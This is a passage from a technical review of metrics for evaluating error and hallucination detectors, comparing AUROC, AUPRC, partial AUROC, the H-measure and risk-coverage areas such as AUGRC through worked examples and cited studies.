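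Baygin and colleagues warn that in real data, score distributions rarely stay fixed when the class mix changes, and the same is true for error detectors. If a benchmark added easy questions that the model answered correctly and with high confidence, errors would become rarer and AUROC would rise, even though the detector was no better at the hard questions. Changing how strictly errors are defined has a similar effect. Richardson and colleagues discuss a simulation in which Cook and Ramadas labelled only the highest values of a continuous quantity as positive. As they raised the cut-off, positives became rarer but also more extreme, and so easier to recognise, and AUROC rose. If the endoscopy benchmark had counted only the worst answers as hallucinations, its AUROCs might have risen for the same reason.

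### Measuring only the left end of the ROC curve

A partial AUROC measures the area up to some maximum FPR and so ignores thresholds with more false alarms than users would accept. Richardson and colleagues tested it on two classifiers taken from the simulation of Saito and Rehmsmeier. One is good at early retrieval, which means that many positives are at the very top of its ranking. Its positives have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its negatives cluster near 0. The other is poor at early retrieval, with negatives spread evenly and positives clustered near 1. These distributions give simple ROC curves:

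- good early retrieval: TPR = FPR^(1/4)
- poor early retrieval: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴

Both curves enclose an area of exactly 0.80, but they cross at an FPR of about 0.28. Up to an FPR of 0.10, the areas are 0.045 and 0.018. These raw numbers are hard to read because even a perfect classifier can't get more than 0.10. The McClish scaling, named after the statistician who proposed it, fixes this:

scaled area = ½ · (1 + (A − m) / (M − m))

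Here A is the area up to the maximum FPR, which is c, M = c is the area of a perfect ranking, and m = c²/2 is the area of a random one. A random ranking therefore scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1, as with the full AUROC. The results for the two classifiers are:

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUROC up to FPR 0.10, scaled | 0.71 | 0.57 |
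| AUPRC at a base rate of 50% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC at a base rate of 10% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| AUPRC at a base rate of 1% | 0.26 | 0.03 |

AUPRC also separates the two classifiers, but the gap depends on the base rate. Each classifier's partial AUROC is the same at every base rate, as long as the score distributions stay fixed. A simpler alternative is to report only the TPR at the maximum FPR, which is 0.56 for one classifier and 0.34 for the other.

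On the antibody data, Richardson and colleagues compared a neural model called Paragraph with a simple baseline that uses only how often each position binds. Paragraph had an AUPRC of 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.65 and 0.87 for the baseline. The AUROCs stay the same after random resampling to equal class sizes, so the imbalance does not explain the small gap between them. Paragraph's advantage is concentrated at the top of the ranking, where its scaled partial AUROC up to an FPR of 0.10 was 0.07 higher than the baseline's.

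Choosing the maximum FPR requires judgement about the application. Richardson and colleagues follow their field in using 0.10 and advise changing it only by factors of ten, so that results from different studies stay comparable. For rare errors, as for the laboratory with 100,000 candidate antibodies, 0.10 is much too high. A limit of 0.01 or 0.001 would be closer to what reviewers can handle, but the test set would then need many more correct outputs to measure the area reliably.

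### Correcting AUPRC for the base rate

Since many people find precision more intuitive than FPR, it is tempting to keep AUPRC and remove the effect of the base rate afterwards. Richardson and colleagues tried three simple corrections: subtracting the chance level π, dividing by it, and rescaling so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect ranking 1. None of them worked. For the best classifier in the first table, the corrected values are:

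| Correction | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| AUPRC − π | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC / π | 1.7 | 4.8 | 12 |
| (AUPRC − π) / (1 − π) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

A successful correction would give the same number in all three columns. After subtraction, the best classifier at a 1% base rate still scores lower than the worst classifier at 50%, which gets 0.13. Division overcorrects, giving the worst classifier 1.8 at a 1% base rate, slightly more than the best one's 1.7 at 50%. Boyd and colleagues' rescaling, which uses the worst possible ranking as its baseline instead of a random one, doesn't help much, giving 0.79, 0.45 and 0.11.

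These corrections fail because AUPRC averages precision over many depths, and precision falls faster at some depths than at others. As the base rate goes from 50% to 1%, precision drops from 99% to 50% where TPR is 100 times FPR, but from 67% to 2% where TPR is only twice FPR. How fast AUPRC falls therefore depends on how many errors the detector finds at each ratio of TPR to FPR. The best normal classifier and the one with good early retrieval have almost the same AUPRC at a base rate of 50%, 0.85 and 0.84, but at 1% they have 0.12 and 0.26, so no formula that takes only AUPRC and π could predict both results.

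A more thorough approach changes the curve before taking the area. In 2015, Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, proposed replacing both axes. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance across groups of patients, give the definitions as

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) · precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) · recall)

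Substituting the formula for precision into the first line gives 1 − FPR/TPR, and the base rate cancels out. For a random ranking, TPR equals FPR, so the precision gain is 0 at every depth. Sutariya and Petersen therefore count the area under this curve among the metrics that don't depend on the base rate.

The vertical axis and the chance level do not depend on the base rate π, but the area does, because recall gain still contains π. For the classifier with good early retrieval, the area is 1 − π(1 + π)/2, or 0.625, 0.945 and 0.995 at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. Its ROC curve is the same in all three cases, but the scaling of the recall-gain axis changes. At a base rate of 1%, nine-tenths of that axis covers recalls between 1% and about 9%, where this classifier makes hardly any mistakes.

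The area can also be undefined. It is measured from a recall gain of 0, where recall equals π, so the curve needs a point at or below that recall. Sutariya and Petersen found that small or very imbalanced samples often have no such point. In the list of ten outputs, for example, the top-ranked output is an error, so recall starts at 0.33, above the base rate of 0.30. If a single error has the highest score, a set with a 1% base rate needs at least 100 errors, and so at least 10,000 outputs, for the area to be defined. Sutariya and Petersen offer a partial version of the area that starts at a higher recall gain.

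Siblini and colleagues (2020) replace the test set's base rate with a reference base rate π₀ in the formula for precision at every threshold. The area under the resulting curve stays the same when only the class sizes change, because it depends on the ROC curve and a shared π₀. With π₀ = 0.5, the best simulated classifier would have an expected AUPRC of 0.85 in all three columns. This correction works where the simple ones fail because it uses the whole ranking. Like AUROC, it requires the score distributions within each class to stay fixed.

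Recomputing average precision from a high base rate to a much lower one is risky in small samples. Baygin and colleagues drew 100 positives and 100 negatives from the distributions of the best classifier above, then repeated every negative 99 times to get a base rate of 1%, which is equivalent to setting π₀ to 0.01. AUROC was 0.866 before and after, close to the expected 0.856. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, but the expected value at 1% is only about 0.12. The excess probably comes from positives that outranked all 100 distinct negatives and so counted as found with no false alarms. With 9,900 independent negatives, some would very likely have outranked those positives.

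### How software computes AUPRC

Different programs can also return different AUPRC values for the same scores. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, compared ten tools that they estimate more than 3,000 published studies had used. For one classifier of immune cells, the tools returned six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684, though most of the tools agreed on AUROC.

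The differences arise where programs join the points of the curve. Every distinct score gives one point, and outputs with the same score share one. Davis and Goadrich work through a case with 20 positives. At one point, the classifier has found 5 of them with 5 false positives, so its precision is 0.50. At the next, it has found 10 with 30 false positives, and precision is 0.25. The 30 outputs in between are tied, with five false positives for every true one. After one more true positive, the expected count is 6 true and 10 false, for a precision of 0.375, whereas a straight line between the two points would give 0.45. Over the whole stretch, the methods assign these mean precisions:

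| Method | Mean precision between the two points |
|---|---|
| Step (average precision) | 0.25 |
| Expected precision in a random order of the ties | 0.32 |
| Straight line | 0.375 |

Average precision is the most conservative, because it gives all tied errors the precision at the end of the tie. The straight line overestimates the area. In an extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the correct area is 0.031 and the straight-line area is 0.50.

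Drawing straight lines between points can inflate the area even for a useless detector. Suppose a detector gives every output the same score and 1% of outputs are errors. Its curve has only one real point, at a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. Some programs add a starting point at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and a straight line between the two points gives an area of 0.505. Average precision is 0.01, which correctly equals the error rate.

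Ties are common in error detection. A detector that counts how many of ten sampled answers contradict the original has at most eleven distinct scores. With continuous scores, the choice of method matters much less. In the example where rounding to seven values widened the gap between the two areas, Baygin and colleagues got 0.354 and 0.353 before rounding.

The choice can also change which method wins a comparison. Chen and colleagues recomputed the results of a contest between 13 teams to predict a complication of pregnancy. One team came first under some of the tools' settings, tenth under others and last under the rest. Chen and colleagues advise against joining points with straight lines and ask researchers to state the tool, its version and the method it uses. The popular Python library scikit-learn offers both average precision and the functions needed to compute a straight-line area,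 so researchers who name only the library haven't specified the method.

The chance level needs some care too when a test set contains few errors. In a random ranking of N outputs with P errors, an error at rank i has an expected precision of (1 + (i − 1)(P − 1)/(N − 1)) / i, because it counts itself and a proportional share of the others. Averaging over all ranks gives

expected average precision = (H + (N − H) · (P − 1)/(N − 1)) / N

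where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With 100 errors, the excess over π is negligible. The formula gives 0.512 for 200 outputs and 0.011 for 10,000, and Baygin and colleagues got the same values by shuffling. With 5 errors among 1,000 outputs, however, the chance level is 0.0115, more than twice the base rate of 0.005.

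## Which ranking mistakes AUROC and AUPRC reward

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which ranking mistakes matter to the user, rather than on class imbalance, because the metrics differ in which mistakes they penalise most. When the ROC curves of two detectors cross and the metrics disagree about which detector is better, researchers often use imbalance to decide and trust AUPRC if positives are rare.

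### Both areas as averages of the false positive rate

Their first theorem writes both areas in the same form. Take each error in turn, set the threshold at its score, and note the FPR and the flagged share s, which is the share of all outputs that score at least as high. Averaging over the errors then gives

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · mean of (FPR / s)

The first line holds because the FPR at an error's score is the share of correct outputs ranked above it. The second holds because false alarms make up (1 − π) · FPR / s of the flagged outputs, precision is the remaining share, and AUPRC averages precision over the errors.

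The factor 1 − π is the same for every detector on one set of outputs, so the division by s distinguishes the two areas. Near the top of the ranking, s is small, so each correct output ranked above an error lowers AUPRC a lot. Halfway down, s is 0.5, and a correct output ranked above an error lowers AUPRC much less.

Two rankings of ten outputs, each with two errors, show the effect:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
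|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1 and 8 | 4 and 5 |
| Correct outputs above each error | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| FPR at each error | 0 and 0.75 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Flagged share at each error | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Average precision | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| Reviews needed to find one error | 1 | 4 |
| Reviews needed to find both errors | 8 | 5 |

Both rankings misorder six of the 16 pairs of an error and a correct output, so they have the same AUROC. Average precision is almost twice as high for ranking A, because A puts an error first and its six misordered pairs all involve an error far down the list. A random order has an expected average precision of 0.37, so ranking B looks worse than chance by average precision but better than chance by AUROC.

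Ranking A is better for someone with time for one or two reviews. Someone who has to find both errors is better off with B, which takes five reviews instead of eight. The base rate is 20% for both rankings, so knowing it doesn't help with the choice.

### Fixing one mistake at a time

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as an error ranked directly below a correct output, and a fix as swapping the two. With P errors and C correct outputs, a fix adds 1/(P · C) to AUROC wherever it happens, because it reverses exactly one pair. According to their second theorem, a fix always adds more to AUPRC when it happens higher in the ranking.

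This is usually true, but there are exceptions. Suppose the j-th error from the top moves from rank r to rank r − 1. Precision at that error rises from j/r to j/(r − 1) and stays the same at all the others, so average precision gains

j / (P · r · (r − 1))

The gain from fixing a mistake shrinks roughly with the square of the rank, but it also grows with j, the number of errors found so far. If the errors in a list of ten are at ranks 6 and 8, average precision is 0.208. Fixing the mistake at rank 8 raises it to 0.226, slightly more than the 0.225 from fixing the one at rank 6. The proof misses such cases because it treats the flagged share as constant, but a fix also reduces the flagged share at that error. The theorem holds for any two mistakes where precision after the fix is no higher at the lower error than at the upper one. That should cover most mistakes of a useful detector, since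 its precision tends to fall further down the ranking.

Average precision favors fixes near the top of the ranking much more strongly when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are errors. If the first error is at rank 2, moving it up to rank 1 adds 0.005 to average precision. If the ninetieth error is at rank 5,000, moving it up one rank adds about 1/140,000 as much. Both moves add the same amount to AUROC, about one-millionth. A researcher who tunes a detector by average precision therefore has almost no reason to improve the lower half of its ranking.

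### Groups with different base rates

If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong on one topic and 1% on another, McDermott and colleagues worry that AUPRC would push researchers to improve the ranking for the first topic at the expense of the second. This matters most when the comparison is between groups of people rather than topics.

Their third theorem assumes that the scores are perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the probability that the single fix that raises AUPRC most involves only outputs from the other group approaches 1. Calibrated scores average to the base rate, so few outputs in a low-error group can have high scores. At a base rate of 1%, at most 2% of outputs can score above 0.5, compared with at most 10% at a base rate of 5%. The group with more errors therefore makes up most of the top of the ranking, where fixes raise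 AUPRC most.

Many error detectors don't meet the calibration assumption. Entropy, for example, isn't a probability of error, and it could be high on a topic where the model is usually right. The limit is also less informative than it looks, because in a test set of fixed size, a group whose base rate approaches zero eventually contains no errors, so any mistakes left are in the other group. This is also true with AUROC. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether AUPRC does harm at realistic base rates.

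McDermott and colleagues simulated two equally large groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. They started from rankings with an AUROC of about 0.85, improved them step by step, and repeated this on 20 random datasets. In one experiment, they fixed one mistake at each step, either a random one to imitate optimising AUROC or the highest-scoring one to imitate optimising AUPRC. In another, they tried 15 random shuffles at each step, moving scores by up to three positions, and kept the shuffle with the best AUROC or AUPRC.

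Selecting by AUROC improved both groups together. Selecting by AUPRC mostly improved the 5% group, and in the shuffling experiment the 1% group's own AUROC fell. Part of the first experiment's result is built into its design, because its rule for AUPRC is to fix the top mistake. The shuffling experiment is a better test, but it had only 100 outputs per group, so the 1% group had one error and its AUROC depended entirely on where that error ranked.

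They also trained decision-tree models on four real datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. These are the shares of positives, in per cent, in the two groups of each comparison:

| Dataset and positive class | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 30.1 and 10.7 | 24.6 and 12.2 |
| COMPAS: reoffended within two years | 52.0 and 39.4 | 55.4 and 42.3 |
| LSAC: passed the bar exam | 96.0 and 95.0 | 96.5 and 77.2 |
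| MIMIC: died in intensive care | 12.5 and 11.9 | 13.9 and 9.3 |

For each comparison, McDermott and colleagues trained many models that gave different weights to the two groups. They then checked whether an advantage for the higher-base-rate group was more closely associated with a high overall AUPRC than with a high overall AUROC. Results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-base-rate group when the rates differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between this effect and the ratio of base rates was 0.905.

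That fits the proposed mechanism, but eight overlapping comparisons from four datasets are not much evidence. The largest ratio of base rates was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulation, and positives made up at least 9% of every group. We don't yet know how strong the effect would be for an error detector when only 1% of outputs are errors.

Overall AUROC isn't neutral between groups either. If two equally large groups have error rates of 5% and 1%, a detector that gives every output in the first group the same high score and every output in the second the same low score gets an AUROC of 0.67. Its scores don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones within either group. Computing the chosen metric separately for each group reveals this failure and also shows whether one group's ranking is getting worse.

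### Where the preference for AUPRC comes from

To find out how common the belief in AUPRC is, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million preprints and several sets of conference papers. A keyword filter left 8,244 preprints that mention both areas. Two language models narrowed these down, and the team checked the candidates by hand. They report 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. (The automated steps left only about 200, so many of the rest presumably came from their manual search.)

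Of the 424 papers, 167 gave no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, which appeared in 144 papers. They warned about ROC curves but never wrote that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better way to choose between models. Readers can use a curve to look up the operating points that matter to them, but the area under it averages over all of them.

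The claim still appears in new papers. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and argues that even a large improvement in finding positives may barely change AUROC. Whether it does depends on where in the ranking the improvement happens. With P errors, moving one from the middle of the correct outputs to the top adds 0.5/P to AUROC, however many correct outputs there are. With ten errors, that is a gain of 0.05. But if there are 10,000 correct outputs, reducing the number ranked above an error from 200 to 10 adds only 0.019/P, although it could save a reviewer most of a day.

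*Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on detecting faults in industrial data, prefers AUPRC when classes are imbalanced because precision ignores true negatives. McDermott and colleagues argue that this is not an advantage in itself. Once the class sizes are fixed, the number of false positives determines the number of true negatives, and both AUROC and AUPRC can be written in terms of the false positive rate.

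A third argument is that AUPRC is stricter because its values are lower, but low values alone don't help in choosing a model. McDermott and colleagues point out that anyone can make AUROC values smaller by raising them to a power, without changing the order of the models. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, gives the lower values as one reason for selecting models by average precision. Its other, better reason is that a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list, where average precision is sensitive. The study also reports AUROC.

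### Does AUROC suit cases where missed errors are costly?

McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing between the metrics by how the model will be used, rather than by class imbalance. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular application in mind, because nobody then knows which mistakes will matter. They also recommend it when several groups have a fair claim to a scarce resource, or when missing a positive does great harm, as in cancer screening. They think AUPRC suits tasks where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups isn't an issue, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

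McDermott and colleagues' advice is least convincing for cases where missing an error would be serious. They reason that users in these cases will set a low threshold, so the mistakes that matter are far down the list. AUPRC largely ignores those mistakes, which is a good reason not to use it here. But AUROC gives every mistake the same weight, and they themselves write that a metric for this situation should favour mistakes with lower scores.

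In the two-error example, a user who must find both errors needs ranking B, but the two rankings have the same AUROC. AUROC can even be higher for the ranking that is worse for this user. If ranking A's second error moves up from rank 8 to rank 7, A's AUROC rises to 0.69 while B's stays at 0.625, but finding both errors takes seven reviews with A and five with B. The number of reviews needed to reach a required recall, such as 95%, directly measures what this user cares about. The FPR at that recall does too, and it doesn't depend on the base rate as long as the score distributions stay fixed.

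Costly misses don't always call for a low threshold, either. Suppose a missed error costs as much as 20 false alarms. Flagging an output is then worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 1/21, or about 5%. When half of all outputs are wrong, nearly every output passes this test. When one in a hundred is wrong, only outputs with unusually high scores do. For the best of the three simulated classifiers of Richardson and colleagues, whose AUROC is 0.86, the cheapest thresholds are:

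| Base rate | Outputs flagged | Errors found | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.7% | 89% |
| 10% | 46% | 90% | 41% |
| 1% | 4% | 38% | 3% |

At a base rate of 1%, the threshold with the lowest total loss misses 62% of the errors, even when a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. Catching more errors would require so many extra reviews that the added false alarms would outweigh the misses avoided. The part of the ranking that matters is therefore near the top, which AUPRC weights most heavily.

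McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone doesn't make AUPRC the better metric. But once we fix how bad false alarms and missed errors are, imbalance helps determine which ranking mistakes matter, so it is more relevant to the choice of metric than they suggest.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, translated AUROC into costs and argued that weighting all mistakes equally is not fair to every detector, even when nobody knows the costs.

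Let c be the cost of a missed error divided by the combined cost of a missed error and a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, c is 0.5, and at 20 to 1 it is 20/21. The average loss per output at a given threshold is, up to a constant,

loss = c · π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) · (1 − π) · FPR

For each c, the loss is smallest when the threshold is the score at which an output's chance of being wrong is 1 − c. Since c is usually unknown, an evaluator can average this smallest loss over many values of c, weighting each value by how plausible it is.

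Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average. If the thresholds are drawn from the detector's own scores, the average smallest loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). But each threshold corresponds to one value of c, and each detector spreads its scores differently, so the weights on the values of c depend on the detector under test. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. He argues that the task should determine how bad a miss is, whichever detector is used.

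Rankings A and B illustrate the problem. If a missed error costs as much as R false alarms, the cheapest threshold for A costs R or 6 false alarms, whichever is less. For B it costs 2R or 3. Ranking A is therefore cheaper when R is below 3, and B is cheaper when R is above 3. In Hand's analysis, AUROC puts 70% of its weight on R = 6 when it scores ranking A, and 50% on R = 1.5 when it scores ranking B. The remaining weight lies at extremes where one kind of mistake costs nothing. (Hand first replaces the ROC curve by its convex hull, which skips thresholds that are never the cheapest. Both rankings have the same area under the hull, 0.81.)

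Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector:

H = 1 − L / L_max

L is the average smallest loss and L_max is its value for a random ranking, so H runs from 0 to 1. For users with no view on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, Hand proposes the weights 6c(1 − c), the Beta(2,2) distribution, which are highest where both kinds are equally bad. With these weights, H is 0.48 for ranking A and 0.20 for ranking B.

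H and AUROC can also rank two models differently on real data. Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers. One had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while the other had an AUROC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both models were poor and the differences were tiny, so the example gives little evidence of how often the choice of metric would matter.

### The reply from Flach and colleagues

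In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accept Hand's algebra but reject one of its assumptions. As a measure of ranking, AUROC means the same thing for every detector, so Hand's objection applies only when people read AUROC as an average of classification losses. Even then, the weights in that average vary between detectors only because Hand assumes that users always choose the threshold that minimizes loss. Flach and colleagues consider that too optimistic, because users may not know the best threshold, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data.

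They assume instead that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen output, whatever the costs, and that all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If the two costs add up to 2, the expected loss is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2

On a given set of outputs, the expected loss from picking thresholds at random depends only on AUROC, and the weights on costs are the same for every detector. AUROC can therefore be read consistently as an average loss, though that average may not describe any real user. With equal class sizes, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because picking thresholds at random wastes much of the ranking's benefit.

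Hand's paper also gives an interpretation of AUROC that fits error detection better. If a reviewer is equally likely to check any fraction of the outputs, the expected recall is π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC, which is 0.60 for both rankings A and B. This interpretation weights all review fractions equally, and the weights are the same for every detector. Equal weights are still implausible for most teams, because a team rarely thinks it is as likely to check 90% of outputs as 1%.

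Flach and colleagues also show that H is close to an older metric, the area under the cost curve. This curve plots the smallest loss against the relative importance of the two kinds of mistake. H differs in using Beta(2,2) weights instead of uniform ones and in depending on the base rate. Flach and colleagues find neither change better justified than the original. Hand concedes that his default weights are arbitrary but considers this less serious than using different weights for different detectors. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) also calls the assumptions behind H arbitrary.

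The default suits rare errors poorly because Beta(2,2) puts only 0.7% of its weight on cases where a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and such cases may be the main reason to use a detector. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) therefore proposes a new default for imbalanced classes. Its weights peak where a miss is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, which is 4 times at a base rate of 20% and 99 times at 1%. Under this default, rankings A and B score 0.46 and 0.29, so A still scores higher, but by less. However, rare errors aren't necessarily serious, and a ratio of 99 would be a poor choice for a user whose rare errors are mostly typos.

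*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) calls H hard to interpret and describes a simpler approach, in which experts such as clinicians state the lowest and highest thresholds they would consider. Evaluators then compare losses within that range. If a team judges a missed error to be as bad as 5 to 20 false alarms, ranking B has a lower loss than ranking A throughout the range, and nobody has to agree on weights.

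## Thirteen confidence scores on six image datasets: when the model's own accuracy counts

AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a detector finds a model's errors, but neither gives a model a higher score for being more accurate. As with the endoscopy models, a detector may have a higher AUROC on one model than on another simply because the first model's errors are easier to spot.

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and its detector has an AUROC of 0.80. A second model makes the same 50 errors and 150 more, most of them easy to spot, so its detector has an AUROC of 0.90. Users of the second model are worse off, because the original 50 errors are as hard to find as before and there are 150 others to deal with.

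Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the classifier's accuracy can affect the results even when researchers only mean to compare detectors. Some confidence scores require changing the classifier itself, for example by using a different loss function or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The classifier then gets different images wrong, and a method that makes it less accurate may gain AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

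Jaeger and colleagues argue that preventing errors and detecting them serve the same goal of avoiding silent failures, the errors that a system lets through. They therefore want one score that measures both. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC would expose the problem, but readers would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

### The risk-coverage curve

The metric they recommend comes from selective classification, in which a system accepts its most confident outputs and rejects the rest, for example by passing them to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

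Here is the earlier list of ten outputs, with errors at ranks 1, 3 and 7, read from the safest output up:

| Outputs accepted | Newly accepted output | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | correct | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | error | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | correct | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | correct | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 | correct | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
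| 8 | error | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | correct | 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | error | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ten selective risks average 0.153, which is the AURC. A random ranking has an expected selective risk of π at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.30. Generalized risk, in the last column, is the number of accepted errors divided by all ten outputs.

The curve ends at the model's error rate, π, for every detector, so AURC depends partly on the model's accuracy. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of π + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π), which is 0.001 when 5% of outputs are errors and 0.021 when 20% are.

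### What one confident error does to AURC

Jaeger and colleagues wrote that AURC directly assesses the rate of silent failures. Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including Jaeger, disagreed. Their paper, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, shows that AURC gives a few confident errors far more weight than the rest.

Take an error at rank t, counting from the safest of N outputs. The system accepts it at every coverage from t/N upwards. When the system accepts k outputs, this error adds 1/k to the selective risk, so its total contribution to AURC is

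(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

In a set of 10,000 outputs, an error at rank 1 adds 0.00098 to AURC, and an error at rank 9,000 adds about 0.00001. The error at rank 1 therefore adds about 93 times as much.

In the list of ten outputs, moving the most confident error from fourth safest to safest raises AURC from 0.153 to 0.337. That is worse than the 0.30 of a random ranking, although the other two errors are still at the risky end and AUROC is 0.62.

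Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs instead of only the accepted ones. An error at rank t then adds 1/N at every coverage where the system accepts it, which averages to (N − t + 1)/N² over the N coverages. (Their appendix has −1 in place of +1, which seems to be a mistake.) With 10,000 outputs, an error at rank 1 counts ten times as much as one at rank 9,000, rather than 93 times as much under selective risk.

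### AUGRC

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, is the average share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted. To see how it depends on accuracy and AUROC, draw two outputs at random and use the score of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the first output is wrong and ranks as safer than the second. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Both outputs are wrong, which has probability π², and the first ranks as safer half the time.
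- The first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability π(1 − π), and the detector puts them in the wrong order, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

With acc = 1 − π for the model's accuracy, adding the two gives

AUGRC = acc · (1 − acc) · (1 − AUROC) + (1 − acc)² / 2

For the ten outputs, this formula gives 0.095, while the last column of the table averages 0.11. The difference is π/(2N), which approaches zero as N grows.

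These are the values for the two models at the start of this section:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AUGRC | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| AUGRC with a random ranking | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| AUGRC with a perfect ranking | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Averaged over all coverages, about 11 of every 1,000 outputs are silent failures with the first model and 36 with the second. A better detector could not bring the second model down to the first model's level, because even a perfect ranking would leave its AUGRC at 0.020. The first model would have the lower AUGRC even if its detector ranked outputs at random.

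Accuracy therefore has a large effect on AUGRC. For the first model, raising accuracy by one point lowers AUGRC as much as raising AUROC by nearly five. This ratio comes from treating every coverage as equally likely, and a team that always accepts 95% of outputs might want to weight accuracy and AUROC differently.

AUGRC is also closely related to Hand's interpretation of AUROC, in which a reviewer is equally likely to check any fraction of the outputs. AUGRC is π times the share of errors that this reviewer can expect to miss, so it always ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC when the model is fixed. It adds information only when the models differ, and it shares AUROC's drawback of covering review depths that no user would choose.

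### Is the weight on confident errors a flaw?

One of the requirements that Traub and colleagues set is that a metric should improve whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AUGRC meets it and AURC doesn't. Two small models show how far AURC can depart from it. Each gives ten outputs. Model X makes two errors, on its safest output and its riskiest one, and model Y makes three, on its fourth, fifth and sixth safest. Both areas are plain averages over the ten coverages:

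| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Model Y is less accurate than X and has the lower AUROC, but it has the better AURC. This result can be reasonable, since someone who accepts only the three safest outputs gets one error from X and none from Y. The requirement uses AUROC to define a good ranking, so any metric that gives extra weight to the safest outputs can fail it. McDermott and colleagues' advice to choose a metric based on which mistakes matter seems to apply here as well. For a team that will accept few outputs, AURC's emphasis on the safest ones is appropriate, although selective risk at the planned coverage would be a more direct measure.

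The better argument against AURC is that wrong labels can distort it. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared DG-Res, a score the classifier is trained to produce, with MCD-PE, the entropy of predictions averaged over many runs with dropout. DG-Res had higher accuracy and higher AUROC, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. Much of the difference came from a handful of confident errors. Four of DG-Res's 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 0.27. For both scores, the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may have penalised DG-Res for labelling mistakes.

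### The benchmark

Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on six image datasets. Some of the scores come straight from the classifier's output, like the largest softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Others average the output over dropout runs, and others require special training, like DeepGamblers, which teaches the classifier to reserve some of its probability for abstaining. For three of the scores, AUGRC came out as follows, multiplied by 1,000:

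| Dataset | Largest softmax probability | With dropout runs | With dropout runs and DeepGamblers training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 48.0 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
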